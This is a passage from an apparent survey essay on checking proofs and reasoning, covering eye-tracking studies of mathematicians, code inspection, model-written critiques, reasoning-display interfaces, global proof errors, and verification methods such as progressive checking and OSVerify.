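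In *Skimming*, a reply from the same year, Inglis and Alcock argued that one early glance at the last line means little, since a blink or head movement can produce it. One mathematician's gaze landed on the last line of the calculus argument after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return there until 51%, after the mathematician had read the argument roughly in order. Inglis and Alcock plotted every fixation (a brief pause of the eyes on one spot) for all 12 readings of that argument and estimated that the fastest first read-through took around 30% of the total time.

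I think Inglis and Alcock have the stronger argument, because the absence of early glances is good evidence that mathematicians didn't skim, and a single glance is poor evidence that they did. But their figures also show that mathematicians spent about half their time on a proof after first reaching its end. They read slowly the first time and then reread a good deal, so they had plenty of time to check how the parts fit together, though later than the interviews suggested.

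Both sides accepted that the proofs were short (the longest was about nine lines) and that experts might skim longer ones. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, therefore recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers of 4 to 53 pages in their own fields. The readings took between 17 and 65 minutes. Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time, and none of the ten readings met this criterion. Five people read more or less straight through, and three read in order and then went back over certain parts. Another got stuck near the beginning, and the tenth looked away from the screen for long periods, probably to take notes.

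None of the ten readers skimmed, so the 95% interval for the share of mathematicians who skim runs up to about 31%. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's 92% unless "skim" means different things in the two studies. Inglis and Alcock suggest that mathematicians may call an hour-long reading of a paper a skim and check it line by line only afterwards, if at all. The set-up may also have discouraged skimming, because readers had to move through the pages one at a time with the cursor keys.

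The ten mathematicians were also reading to write a short review and had not been asked to decide whether the proofs were valid. This may not matter much. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) had experts and novices read one proof to understand it and another to judge it, and found negligible differences in how they read for the two purposes.

Eye movements show the order in which people look at the lines and how long they spend on each, but not what they are thinking about. One of Weber's mathematicians recognised a proof by contradiction from its first line, so a person can work out the structure while reading from top to bottom. Weber's finding that experts check the structure first is therefore compatible with the finding that they do not skim. According to Inglis and Alcock, Weber confirmed that none of his participants skimmed an argument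 while he observed them, whatever they said about their habits.

### What experts do differently

Eye tracking did show some differences between mathematicians and undergraduates. The two groups took about the same time overall, but the undergraduates spent 55% of theirs on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent a similar number of seconds on formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logical links.

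The mathematicians also moved between lines more often than the undergraduates, about 79 times per proof compared with 53. Nearly all of the extra movement was between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock interpret it as a search for the unstated reason that connects a line to the one before it. To test this, they counted how often readers of the primes argument went from a line back to the previous one and then returned. Mathematicians did so 14.9 more times where the new line needed a reason than where it did not, compared with 5.0 more times for undergraduates.

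This result fits the idea that experts work harder at the links between steps, but the argument has six transitions that need a reason and only two that do not. If the counts are totals, a reader who goes back more often at every transition will also show a larger difference. The comparison between the groups is direct, but it does not isolate the effect of reading style. Mathematicians also know far more mathematics, so an undergraduate who copied their eye movements might still accept the false claim about primes.

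Inglis and Alcock propose two remedies. Teachers could train students to ask whether a line needs a reason, work out what it is and then judge it. Authors could also write more of those reasons into the proof, so that readers would only have to judge them. Inglis and Alcock warn that too much detail may make readers less attentive and could distract stronger readers. They had not tested either idea on proof checking. Methods such as Sun's, which have a model expand every step before judging it, apply much the same idea to AI evaluators.

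### Defects spread across a program

Reading line by line is harder when the evidence for an error lies in several places, as it often does in software. Object-oriented programs divide the work among many small routines, and understanding one can mean looking up several others. For example, if one routine returns a price in pence and another, in a different file, treats it as pounds, each may look correct to a reader who sees only its file.

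Dunsmore, Roper and Wood studied such *delocalised* defects in a series of experiments with students around 2000. In *The Development and Evaluation of Three Diverse Techniques for Object-Oriented Code Inspection* (2003), they compared three ways of reading a program:

- Checklist: the inspector works through a list of questions about the code.
- Systematic reading: the inspector follows the dependencies between routines and writes a short description of what each one does.
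- Use cases: the inspector traces typical tasks through the program to see whether it handles them properly.

The checklist was the most effective overall, but the other two techniques had their own strengths, and Dunsmore and colleagues recommended combining techniques. Systematic reading targets delocalised defects most directly, because an inspector must find out what a routine's calls do before describing it. Following a task through the program is closer to judging the whole, since it can reveal that something is missing even if every routine does what its author intended.

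This is a direct comparison of reading methods, which the proof studies lack. It does not compare step verdicts with whole-solution verdicts, because every inspector had the complete program and reported defects anywhere in it. The checklist's result also depends on its questions, and a list less suited to the planted defects would presumably have done worse.

### Critiques written by models

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model could help people find errors by pointing them out. They trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. The critiques also helped with summaries that other people had deliberately made misleading. The researchers found signs that even large models could detect some flaws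 but not describe them.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a model that critiques computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead reviewers. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

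The two studies directly test the value of assistance, but neither compares step verdicts with whole-solution verdicts. The reviewers had the complete summary or program, and the critiques could refer to any part of it. The results suggest that people miss many errors simply because nobody has drawn their attention to the right place, and a step judge could direct them there as well as a critique can.

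The models in these studies are several generations old. Later methods, including those of Shao and colleagues and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use models for much of the filtering that McAleese and colleagues left to people. People have also begun to learn from strong models' objections, as Huang and colleagues did when they audited human grades.

### Displays for checking a model's reasoning

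*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better layout could help people check a model's long reasoning. Some of the 125 participants saw the reasoning as ordinary text. Others used one of three interactive displays, which presented it as text they could move through, as something like a computer program, or as a graph.

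| Display | Errors detected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People using the interactive displays did better on both measures, so they did not find more errors by spending longer on each question. This is direct evidence that presentation affects how well people check. The evidence about step-by-step checking is only suggestive, because the ordinary text also contained the steps and its readers could judge them one at a time. The displays also differed from the text in several ways, so the gain may come from the clearer layout, the interaction or the visible links between steps.

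Chen and colleagues, whose survey found that users struggled to follow long reasoning, built ReasonDiag, a more elaborate display. It divides the reasoning into sentences, and a model identifies the premises of each sentence that makes a checkable claim. To find errors, the system searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates inferences into formulas so that a logic program can test whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The display marks suspicious steps in red and draws lines from them to the later steps that rely on them.

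In one session, a mathematics student used the display to examine 97 steps of a model's reasoning about an arithmetic puzzle. She first compared the types of step and saw that calculations had the most errors. Later she turned to the final answer, which the display marked as depending on an error, and followed the red lines back to a calculation in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. She also read passages in which the model had reached impossible values and gone back to change earlier digits. Tracing an error back from the answer differs from both reading the steps in order and giving a single judgment of the whole solution.

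Another participant examined a model's answer to a question about baseball statistics. An early step gave some figures from memory and marked them as uncertain. Later steps repeated the figures as settled facts, without new evidence. Someone who read only one of the later steps would not know that the figures had been marked as uncertain.

The automatic checks raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested them on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences, which a pool of ten annotators had labelled.

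| Method | Wrong sentences found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5, asked for a yes or no on each sentence | 65.8% | 43.2% |

About seven in ten of ReasonDiag's flags were therefore false. One reason is that its logic program flags any small leap or unstated assumption, much as some of the mathematicians objected to the gap argument. Chen and colleagues consider this acceptable because a false alarm requires only one extra check, whereas a missed error may force the user to search the entire text. That is reasonable if users examine each flag carefully, but users who come to expect false alarms may start to dismiss real errors too.

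The user study does not establish whether the display helps people find errors. Sixteen people used it on two examples, in sessions of about 50 minutes, and then rated it. They gave it 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate wrong steps and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. Some could not follow the lines where many steps were connected. No comparison group read the same reasoning as plain text, and the study collected ratings and interviews but did not count the errors people found. It suggests that people like such a display, but the trial by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues is much better evidence that displays can help people find errors.

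### Referees of AI-written research proofs

The hardest recent test of human checking comes from the First Proof project. For its second batch, in 2026, four AI systems produced 39 solutions. Two or three mathematicians refereed each solution, reading the complete proof and writing a report as they would for a journal.

The available figures show only roughly how often the referees agreed. To build a test set, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* first dropped every solution from one system, whose proofs contained many errors. It then kept only the 16 proofs whose referees either all asked for major revisions or all found the proof essentially flawless.

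Sixteen out of 39 is not an agreement rate, because the dropped solutions may have been the easiest to agree on. If each system contributed about ten solutions, roughly 29 remained after the first cut, and the referees were unanimous in this sense on just over half of them. Even that share could understate agreement, since the rule would also exclude a proof for which every referee wanted only minor changes.

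A rate of about half would be consistent with the disagreement among ProcessBench's experts on hard problems, although those experts also had to name the first wrong step. Referees of a research proof can agree on the verdict but disagree about the error. Two referees may both ask for major revisions because of different passages, and one may be objecting to something the other considers standard knowledge.

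## Errors that no single step contains

In version B of the worked example, each line passes when checked against the line above, yet the last line wrongly gives −2 as a solution of √(x + 6) = x. Reading each line more carefully would not help, because the error is in what the lines together fail to establish.

### Six kinds of global error

Global errors differ in how much text an evaluator must read to catch them. In the table, a lemma is an intermediate result that later parts of a proof use.

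| Fault | Example | What the evaluator has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | A proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 3 for every whole number n covers n = 3k and n = 3k + 1, then stops. | The problem statement and the full list of cases |
| Answer to a different question | Version B shows that any solution must be 3 or −2, but the question asks which numbers are solutions. | The problem statement, the final claim and what the steps prove |
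| Circular support | Lemma 1 relies on lemma 4, and lemma 4 relies on lemma 1. | What every step relies on |
| Term that changes meaning | "Divisor" excludes the number itself in one section and includes it in another. | The step, its premises and the definition behind each premise |
| Result used too strongly | A lemma shows that p² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for odd primes p, and a later step applies it to 2. | The step and the exact wording of the lemma |
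| True statements arranged to mislead | A story tells real events in an order that suggests the wrong cause. | The whole text and a reliable account of the events |

Some of these faults seem global only because the judge sees too little context. Anyone who has the exact wording of the lemma about odd primes can see that it does not apply to 2. The error in the olympiad proof, which used a lemma about signs beyond the cases it covered, was also of this type.

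A change in a term's meaning is harder to see because the premises can still look fine. Suppose section 1 of a proof defines a number's divisor sum to exclude the number itself, so the divisor sum of 6 is 6 and that of 5 is 1. Section 2 includes the number itself and proves that when two numbers share no factor above 1, the divisor sum of their product is the product of their divisor sums. Section 3 combines the two results and concludes that the divisor sum of 30 is 6. The true sum is 42 without 30 itself and 72 with it. A judge who receives the two earlier results without their definitions has no reason to object to the inference. With numbers this small the judge could add up the divisors, but a research proof may not allow such an easy check.

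A proof can be circular even if each of its steps passes a check. If lemma 1 relies on lemma 4 and lemma 4 relies on lemma 1, a judge that assumes cited results are true can pass both. The circle appears only in a record of which statements rely on which, where someone could find it without understanding the mathematics.

A judge needs the problem statement to detect a missing case or an answer to a different question. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) gives an example in which a proof that a series converges shows only that its terms approach zero. This is not enough, because the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also approach zero, but the sum grows without limit. The proof may contain no false line, but it proves something weaker than the question asked for.

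The opposite of the error in version B is even harder to detect, because substitution does not reveal it. Someone could substitute 3 into the original equation, see that it works and stop, without showing that no other number does.

Developers of systems that write long proofs list similar faults. In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) describe how sections that are each plausible can fail when combined into one proof: a section uses an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, a definition changes between sections, a case is missing, or the conclusion does not match the target. Their checklist for reviewers adds circular reasoning and hypotheses strengthened without acknowledgment. They also warn that the assembled proof may treat a claim as settled when the reviewer of one section accepted it only conditionally.

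### Counts of errors in whole proofs

Several recent studies sort proof errors by type, but their categories do not separate local errors from global ones. *ComBench* (2026) assigned one main fault to each failed proof of an olympiad-level combinatorics problem. Of these proofs, 41.2% lacked their core mechanism. False lemmas, faulty inductions, unjustified leaps and incomplete case analyses accounted for 25.5%, and another 11.0% had formatting problems or no score.

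A step judge could catch a missing core mechanism, even though it sounds like a fault of the whole proof, because a proof without its central idea usually has to assert something it has not shown, and the judge could flag that assertion. The 25.5% combines missing cases with false statements, so it does not separate whole-proof errors from single-step errors either.

*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) uses finer categories. It classifies missing edge cases as logical errors, along with inequalities in the wrong direction. It classifies reasoning about a narrower problem as hallucination, along with invented assumptions. Both of its main categories therefore include global and local errors.

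The Trojan-Bench(H) dataset doesn't show how often each kind of error occurs naturally, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. According to *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), 27 of the dataset's 77 proofs contain logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications, while 6 have no inserted error. The researchers used logical gaps most because such gaps are easy to control and spot. The conceptual errors include both wrong constructions and misreadings of the problem.

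The most relevant figure may come from Kong and colleagues, who found structural errors in 22% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. This figure doesn't measure the share of global errors among all errors, and the model missed the structural errors while reading whole proofs.

Judges evidently do not always use the whole text, even when they can see it. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with 48 experts on proofs for 272 university-level problems. The experts' marking scheme explicitly penalised circular reasoning and hidden fallacies. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. These totals do not show how much of the leniency came from missing circular reasoning and how much from missing ordinary errors.

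### Circular logic and missing prerequisites in PRMBench

*PRMBench* reports step-level results for each type of error. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a specified type of error. It has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged more than 92% of the modifications to be correct and reasonable.

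The table gives averages for four proprietary models: GPT-4o, o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0. The score in the last two columns is the average of the ordinary F1 scores for sound steps and wrong steps, and random guessing gets about 50. All figures are out of 100.

| Inserted fault | Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps accepted | Score, models | Score, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular logic | 46.1 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
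| Missing prerequisite | 35.4 | 87.1 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Subtly altered statement | 45.0 | 87.4 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| Statement that contradicts known facts | 62.5 | 86.0 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| False statement made with confidence | 63.5 | 87.9 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| Contradiction between steps | 73.6 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Rule that does not apply in this setting | 80.7 | 81.2 | 70.4 | 81.3 |

The models flagged about a third of the steps with missing prerequisites and just under half of the circular ones. They flagged between 62.5% and 80.7% of the four plainer errors at the bottom of the table. Stricter judging does not explain the gap for missing prerequisites, since the models accepted sound steps at least as often there as in three of those four categories. The pattern was stronger for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the process reward model with the highest overall score, which flagged 22.8% of the circular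 steps and 24.1% of those with missing prerequisites, compared with 51% to 64% for the plainer errors.

People did almost as well on circular logic and missing prerequisites as on the other categories. Those scores came from three volunteers, each of whom handled different categories, with 50 problems per category. A gap of two or three points between categories could therefore come from differences between the volunteers.

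The models flagged 73.6% of contradictions between steps, even though a judge has to compare two places in the solution to notice one. This counts against the idea that the models fail because these faults involve more than one step. It probably matters more that a missing prerequisite leaves nothing on the page to notice, while a contradiction leaves two conflicting statements.

Subtlety also makes errors harder to detect. The models flagged only 45.0% of the subtly altered statements, about the same share as for circular logic, even though a subtly altered statement can be false by itself.

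The circular category is also a poor match for circular support in a proof. Song and colleagues define circular logic as a form of redundancy in which the reasoning goes from A to C, returns to A and then continues to B. This detour adds unnecessary steps but leaves the argument valid, so a judge that checks only validity could reasonably accept it.

Their worked example is closer to the usual meaning. Given that x² − x − 1 = 0, the problem asks for the value of x³ − 2x + 1, which is 2. The altered solution assumes that the value is 2 "for verification", substitutes x + 1 for x², simplifies and concludes that the assumption is correct. But the assumption is stated on one line, so a judge who sees only that line and the problem can object to it. The solution is also easy to fix, because the same substitution proves the result without assuming it. A proof in which two lemmas twenty pages apart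 depend on each other would be a much harder test.

PRMBench therefore gives decent evidence that models overlook omissions more than false statements, and weaker evidence about circularity. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Every inserted fault can be marked at a particular step, so the benchmark doesn't cover omissions that no step reveals.

### True statements in a misleading order

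Stories offer a cleaner test, because someone can rearrange true statements into a false account. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such stories. In the paper's illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and later she goes out with John. The false version describes the same real events but puts the outing first, so the violence appears to be a reaction to it.

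The benchmark's 1,303 items start from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them by a controlled amount. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the previous one. The share of all pairs of events that are in the wrong order ranges from 80% to 90% in the easiest version and from 5% to 15% in the hardest. Human annotators checked 200 of the stories and found that at least 96% at each difficulty level had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events intact.

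Each evaluator scored how well a story matched its source. The sources average about 4,200 words. The table shows the percentage chance that an evaluator scores a true summary above a rearranged one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Evaluator | What it judges | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Each fact separately | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
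| ROUGE-2 | Overlap of word pairs with the source | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole story | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Each fact, plus the order of events | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FactScore did no better than chance, and worse than a crude count of shared word pairs. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.2 when given the whole story. The gap of nearly 14 points is among the clearest evidence that splitting a text can remove information an evaluator needs. It is also nearly inevitable, because FactScore doesn't check order and every fact it does check is true.

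Models had to read the whole story, but that was far from enough. A score of 64.2 is poor, and several small models that read the whole story scored at chance. The tests did not include a model from 2026, and a stronger model might do much better. Models wrote all the stories, so the results may not carry over to misleading accounts that people write.

DoveScore is the researchers' own method. It separates events from descriptive facts that have no place in time, checks each against the source, and then compares the order of the events in the story with their order in the source. If α is the share of facts that are events, the score is

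α × (share of events that are true) × (1 − share of event pairs out of order) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts that are true)

If a story has eight events and two descriptive facts, all true, but 30% of the event pairs are out of order, counting true facts gives a score of 1, while DoveScore gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76. Adding the comparison of event order raised fact-by-fact checking from chance to about the level of reading the whole story.

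### Turning a global error into a step

DoveScore works by asking explicitly about something the story only implied. A defender of step checking could argue that the same remedy works everywhere. If a solution has to state its final claim and include a step justifying that the argument covers it, every global error becomes a false or unsupported step that a step judge can catch.

Requiring a solution to state its implicit claims often turns a missing case into a false step. If the proof about n³ − n had to include the line "these cases are exhaustive: every whole number has the form 3k or 3k + 1", a judge could reject that line without reading anything else, since 5 has neither form. Similarly, Version B would have to include the claim that 3 and −2 both satisfy √(x + 6) = x, and substituting −2 would show that the claim is false.

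Under the any-flag rule, one such line could make incomplete solutions much more likely to be rejected. If verdicts are independent, the judge who flags 70% of wrong steps and 3% of sound ones rejects only 26% of ten-step solutions that omit a case but have no wrong step. Adding a line that falsely claims to cover every case raises that to 78%. Adding a true coverage line to correct solutions lowers their acceptance from 74% to 72%. These figures assume that the judge catches false claims about coverage as reliably as other errors. PRMBench gives some support for the general idea, because the models tested on it flagged statements that contradict known facts far more often than missing prerequisites.

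Circular support is even easier to rule out in principle. If each statement has a number and can cite only statements with lower numbers, a chain of citations can never return to the statement where it started. A simple program can enforce this rule, but it cannot detect a premise that the author used without citing, or a conclusion that reappears as a premise in different words.

The most basic requirement of this remedy is that someone writes the extra line. If the solver did not, the evaluator must write it, and so still has to read the whole proof before giving a verdict, to collect the cases it treats.

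A proof must also argue every case it lists. Suppose the proof about n³ − n states that every whole number has the form 3k, 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, but omits the argument for 3k + 2. That statement is true, and so are the steps that follow it. To find the error, an evaluator must check that each listed case has its own argument.

Many proofs already end with a line such as "so the claim holds for every n", which a judge could treat as the statement that the cases cover every n. But that line depends on the result of every case. Unless each case ends with a clear statement of what it has shown, the judge has to read the entire proof to check the last step, and is then effectively judging the whole solution.

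A further assumption is that the judge sees the original question. A solver who misreads "find all real solutions" as "find all whole-number solutions" may restate the problem that way at the start. The final answer will then match the restated problem, and a judge who relies on the restatement will miss the error.

Each module must also include the definitions its statements rely on. The prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tells the judge to reject a module that uses one term with different meanings, rather than guess which meaning the author intended. A judge checking a single module can then catch a change in a term's meaning, provided that the rewriting has copied the relevant definitions into that module.

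A judge that demands every justification in writing can also reject good proofs, because few mathematicians would write, for example, that every whole number is even or odd. To avoid this, the same prompt has the judge classify each fault as a genuine gap, an acceptable omission or something a small repair would fix.

Sun's experiment gives little evidence about whether the remedy catches missing cases or circular arguments, although the agent lists each step's premises and treats assumptions made for one case as expired once that case ends. Sun reports that the two flawed proofs that the agent caught and the one-prompt method missed presented false mathematical facts, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking form. The gain therefore came from checking outside results more carefully. Sun also did not have a program check that the agent listed the premises correctly.

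Formal languages such as Lean come closest to meeting all the conditions. The checking program rejects proofs with an untreated case, circular reasoning or a lemma applied beyond its hypotheses. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, so one kind of global error remains. For proofs in ordinary language, the remedy is useful where the needed lines are predictable, as with lists of cases and equations to solve, but much less convincing where nobody knows in advance which line is missing.

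### Why benchmarks cannot show how many global errors evaluators miss

Most step-checking benchmarks, including those of Pandit and colleagues and Kong and colleagues, assign every error to a step. *FaithSieve* (2026) likewise defines the first erroneous step as the earliest one that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* reports the average position of the first error as a percentage of the proof's length, although one of its error categories, reasoning about a narrower problem, may have no clear position.

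These definitions make scoring possible, but they hide global errors in two ways. When annotators assign an omission to a line by convention, the label doesn't record that the fault was an omission, so a judge who flags that line because of an imagined algebra slip gets the same credit as one who noticed the missing case. When annotators find no line to blame, the solution counts as correct, and a judge who rightly rejects it appears to have raised a false alarm. The Hard2Verify solution that lacked its upper bound counted as correct for this reason until other researchers relabelled it.

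Comparisons of methods have a similar gap. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* found that searching the parts of a proof as well as the whole raised detection. Every version it compared included a search of the whole, so the results do not show what a search of the parts alone would miss.

A direct test would start with correct proofs and remove one case, or one direction of an "if and only if", without introducing a false statement before the conclusion. Evaluators would then judge the damaged proofs both in one pass and step by step, at the same false-rejection rate. Only some of the proofs should end by explicitly claiming to have covered every case or direction, because without that claim the step judge may have nothing to reject.

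## Checking the parts and the whole together

An evaluator can miss an omitted case if it checks only the parts of a solution, or overlook a wrong sign if it reads only the whole. Doing both can catch more errors, but each additional check is another chance to reject a correct solution, so designs that combine the two need a way to limit false rejections.

### The whole proof, then halves, then quarters

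Huang and colleagues use the term *pessimistic verification* for applying the any-flag rule to several checks of the same proof. The simplest version repeats the same check of the whole proof. Their *progressive* version changes what the model looks at:

1. The model checks the whole proof. If it reports a serious error, the program rejects the proof and stops.
2. Otherwise the program cuts the proof in half, and the model checks each half in a separate call.
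3. If both halves pass, the program cuts them in half again, and so on for a set number of rounds.

With n rounds there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ⁿ − 1 checks, or seven for three rounds.

When the model checks a part, it still sees the problem and the complete proof, but its instructions are to look for errors only in the marked passage. Only the prompt for the whole proof includes an instruction to check whether the solution derives the required conclusion. The model therefore has only one good chance to catch an omitted case, in the first check, however many rounds follow.

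With GPT-5-mini, three rounds of the progressive method rejected a few more correct proofs than a single check did, but nearly matched the balanced F1 of twelve whole-proof checks at a fifth of the cost. With the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method raised balanced F1 from 0.52 to 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 from twelve whole-proof checks, and used less than a third as many tokens as those checks.

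Some of that saving comes from stopping early rather than from splitting. With GPT-5-mini, the twelve checks cost almost exactly twelve times as much as one, so Huang and colleagues evidently ran all twelve even when the first had already rejected the proof. The first check caught about 68% of the flawed proofs, and stopping there would have avoided eleven checks on each of them. The progressive method stops early, so a fair cost comparison would let both methods do so.

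A third version cuts the proof into chunks with a fixed number of lines and checks each chunk once, without a separate check of the whole. Huang and colleagues report that this version gained more than repeated whole-proof checks for the same computing budget, provided the chunks were small enough, but that its results varied more between datasets. One possible reason is that its prompt doesn't tell the evaluator to check whether the proof reaches the required conclusion, which would hurt results most on a dataset with many incomplete proofs.

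They also put the checks in a loop, in which Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof, checks it and revises it until it passes. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model scored 13 of 42 points without the loop, 17 with twelve whole-proof checks and 22 with progressive checks. The progressive checks used a quarter fewer tokens than the twelve whole-proof checks. Four of the five points between the last two scores come from one problem, so I think the difference is weak evidence that progressive checks work better.

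### Why majority votes lose rare detections

Huang and colleagues used extra computation to repeat a check and take the majority verdict, but balanced F1 barely changed as they added votes. Their explanation, already suggested for Hard2Verify, is that the majority outvotes the few checks that detect the mistake.

Pandit and colleagues also gained almost nothing from majority votes on Hard2Verify, but they raised gpt-oss-20B's step score from 59.7 to 70.9 by letting it reason for longer. They suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, so thinking more about each step helps more than making several rushed judgements. That may explain why longer reasoning helps, but a majority vote also failed when each check gave a single verdict on the whole proof. The outvoting explanation accounts for the failure of voting both on steps and on whole proofs.

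*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct support for it. When the researchers read sampled judgements of flawed proofs, they found that the model had often spotted the mistake in at least one judgement. They also had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts at two hard olympiad problems. Every attempt contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, and taking the majority of five judgements did not fix this.

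One remedy tested was to show the model several of its own judgements of a proof and have it choose the best one. For gpt-oss-120b on 204 competition proofs, the reported precision and recall imply that this cut the number of flawed proofs it accepted by about a third, but also lowered its acceptance of correct proofs from 99% to 91%.

Votes are also more useful when the cut-off for rejecting a solution isn't fixed at half. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* counts how many of 16 judgements reject a solution and looks for the best cut-off that keeps false rejections at or below 5%. For gpt-oss-120b on the Putnam problems, requiring all 16 votes to reject caught 19.7% of the flawed solutions, about half as many as the best cut-off. Adding more votes did not help in a separate run, where the detection rate was 41.4% with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64.

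### Looking for errors first and judging them afterwards

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* introduced OSVerify in October 2026, a method that separates the search for errors from the decision to reject. A *proposer* looks for possible errors and can flag them liberally, because a *validator* examines each one before it counts. In the main tests, the same model plays both roles.

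1. The model splits the solution in two at a suitable boundary, then splits each part again. It can stop early if a part is too small to divide usefully. At a depth of two, this gives the whole, two halves and four quarters.
2. The proposer searches each of these pieces with the problem and the complete solution in view. For every error it reports, it must give the location, the claim it disputes, what is wrong and how the fault affects the result.
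3. The validator receives the problem, the complete solution and one proposed error. It labels the error as not real, real but minor, or substantial, and does this 16 times.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any of its proposed errors received. The program rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

This is still the any-flag rule, since one confirmed error is enough to reject. But the validator now has to support a doubtful objection repeatedly to confirm it. If confirmation takes 14 of 16 votes and the votes are independent, an objection that the validator supports half the time has a 0.2% chance of being confirmed, while one that it supports 95% of the time has a 96% chance.

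The researchers let only the search of the whole solution report that an answer is incomplete, since half a proof will naturally look unfinished. An answer is incomplete if, for example, it gives a construction but no proof that the construction is optimal. As in progressive checking, this kind of global error normally gets a single search.

The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions rejected when false rejections are at most 5%. Voting means judging the whole solution 16 times and using the best cut-off. The research proofs are 94 human and AI solutions to the First Proof problems.

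| Solutions | gpt-oss-120b, voting | gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | GPT-5-mini, voting | GPT-5-mini, OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 58.1 | 82.9 |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Research proofs | 35.9 | 58.0 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

The gains are large except for GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify, where voting already worked well. If one candidate in twenty is correct and gpt-oss-120b filters the candidates with its Putnam100 detection rates, an expert would read about 6.9 solutions for each correct one, compared with 13.3 after voting.

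OSVerify also used far more computation than 16 votes in that comparison. On Hard2Verify with gpt-oss-120b, it took about 187,000 tokens per solution, roughly half of them for validation. But OSVerify still did better when both methods used the same amount of computation. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, it caught 86.2% of the flawed solutions, compared with 41.4% for voting. The 86.2% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best combination of depth and votes for each token budget after seeing the results.

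They also set the thresholds in the table on the test solutions themselves, and a 5% limit allows only two false rejections on Putnam100 and one on each of the other sets. A further test on Putnam100 instead used a threshold set on 100 other correct solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones. Voting could not guarantee the 5% limit without accepting every solution, so it rejected none. With a 10% limit, voting rejected 17 of the 58 flawed solutions and OSVerify rejected 47.

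Another weakness of Putnam100 is that all its correct solutions are official ones and all its flawed ones come from language models, so a judge may partly be responding to style. Voting would benefit from a difference in style too, so I doubt it explains the gap between the two methods. It matters more for a version of the validator trained partly on other Putnam solutions. Training raised the detection rate of gpt-oss-120b from 70.4% to 89.6% on Putnam100, but only from 58.0% to 62.3% on the research proofs, and lowered it slightly on Hard2Verify.

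The researchers then used OSVerify with frontier models on real papers. It found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results still held after correction. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and twelve rounds of review by other AI systems had missed the error. These results don't show how many false objections experts would have to dismiss to find such mistakes.

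### Is a named error easier to judge?

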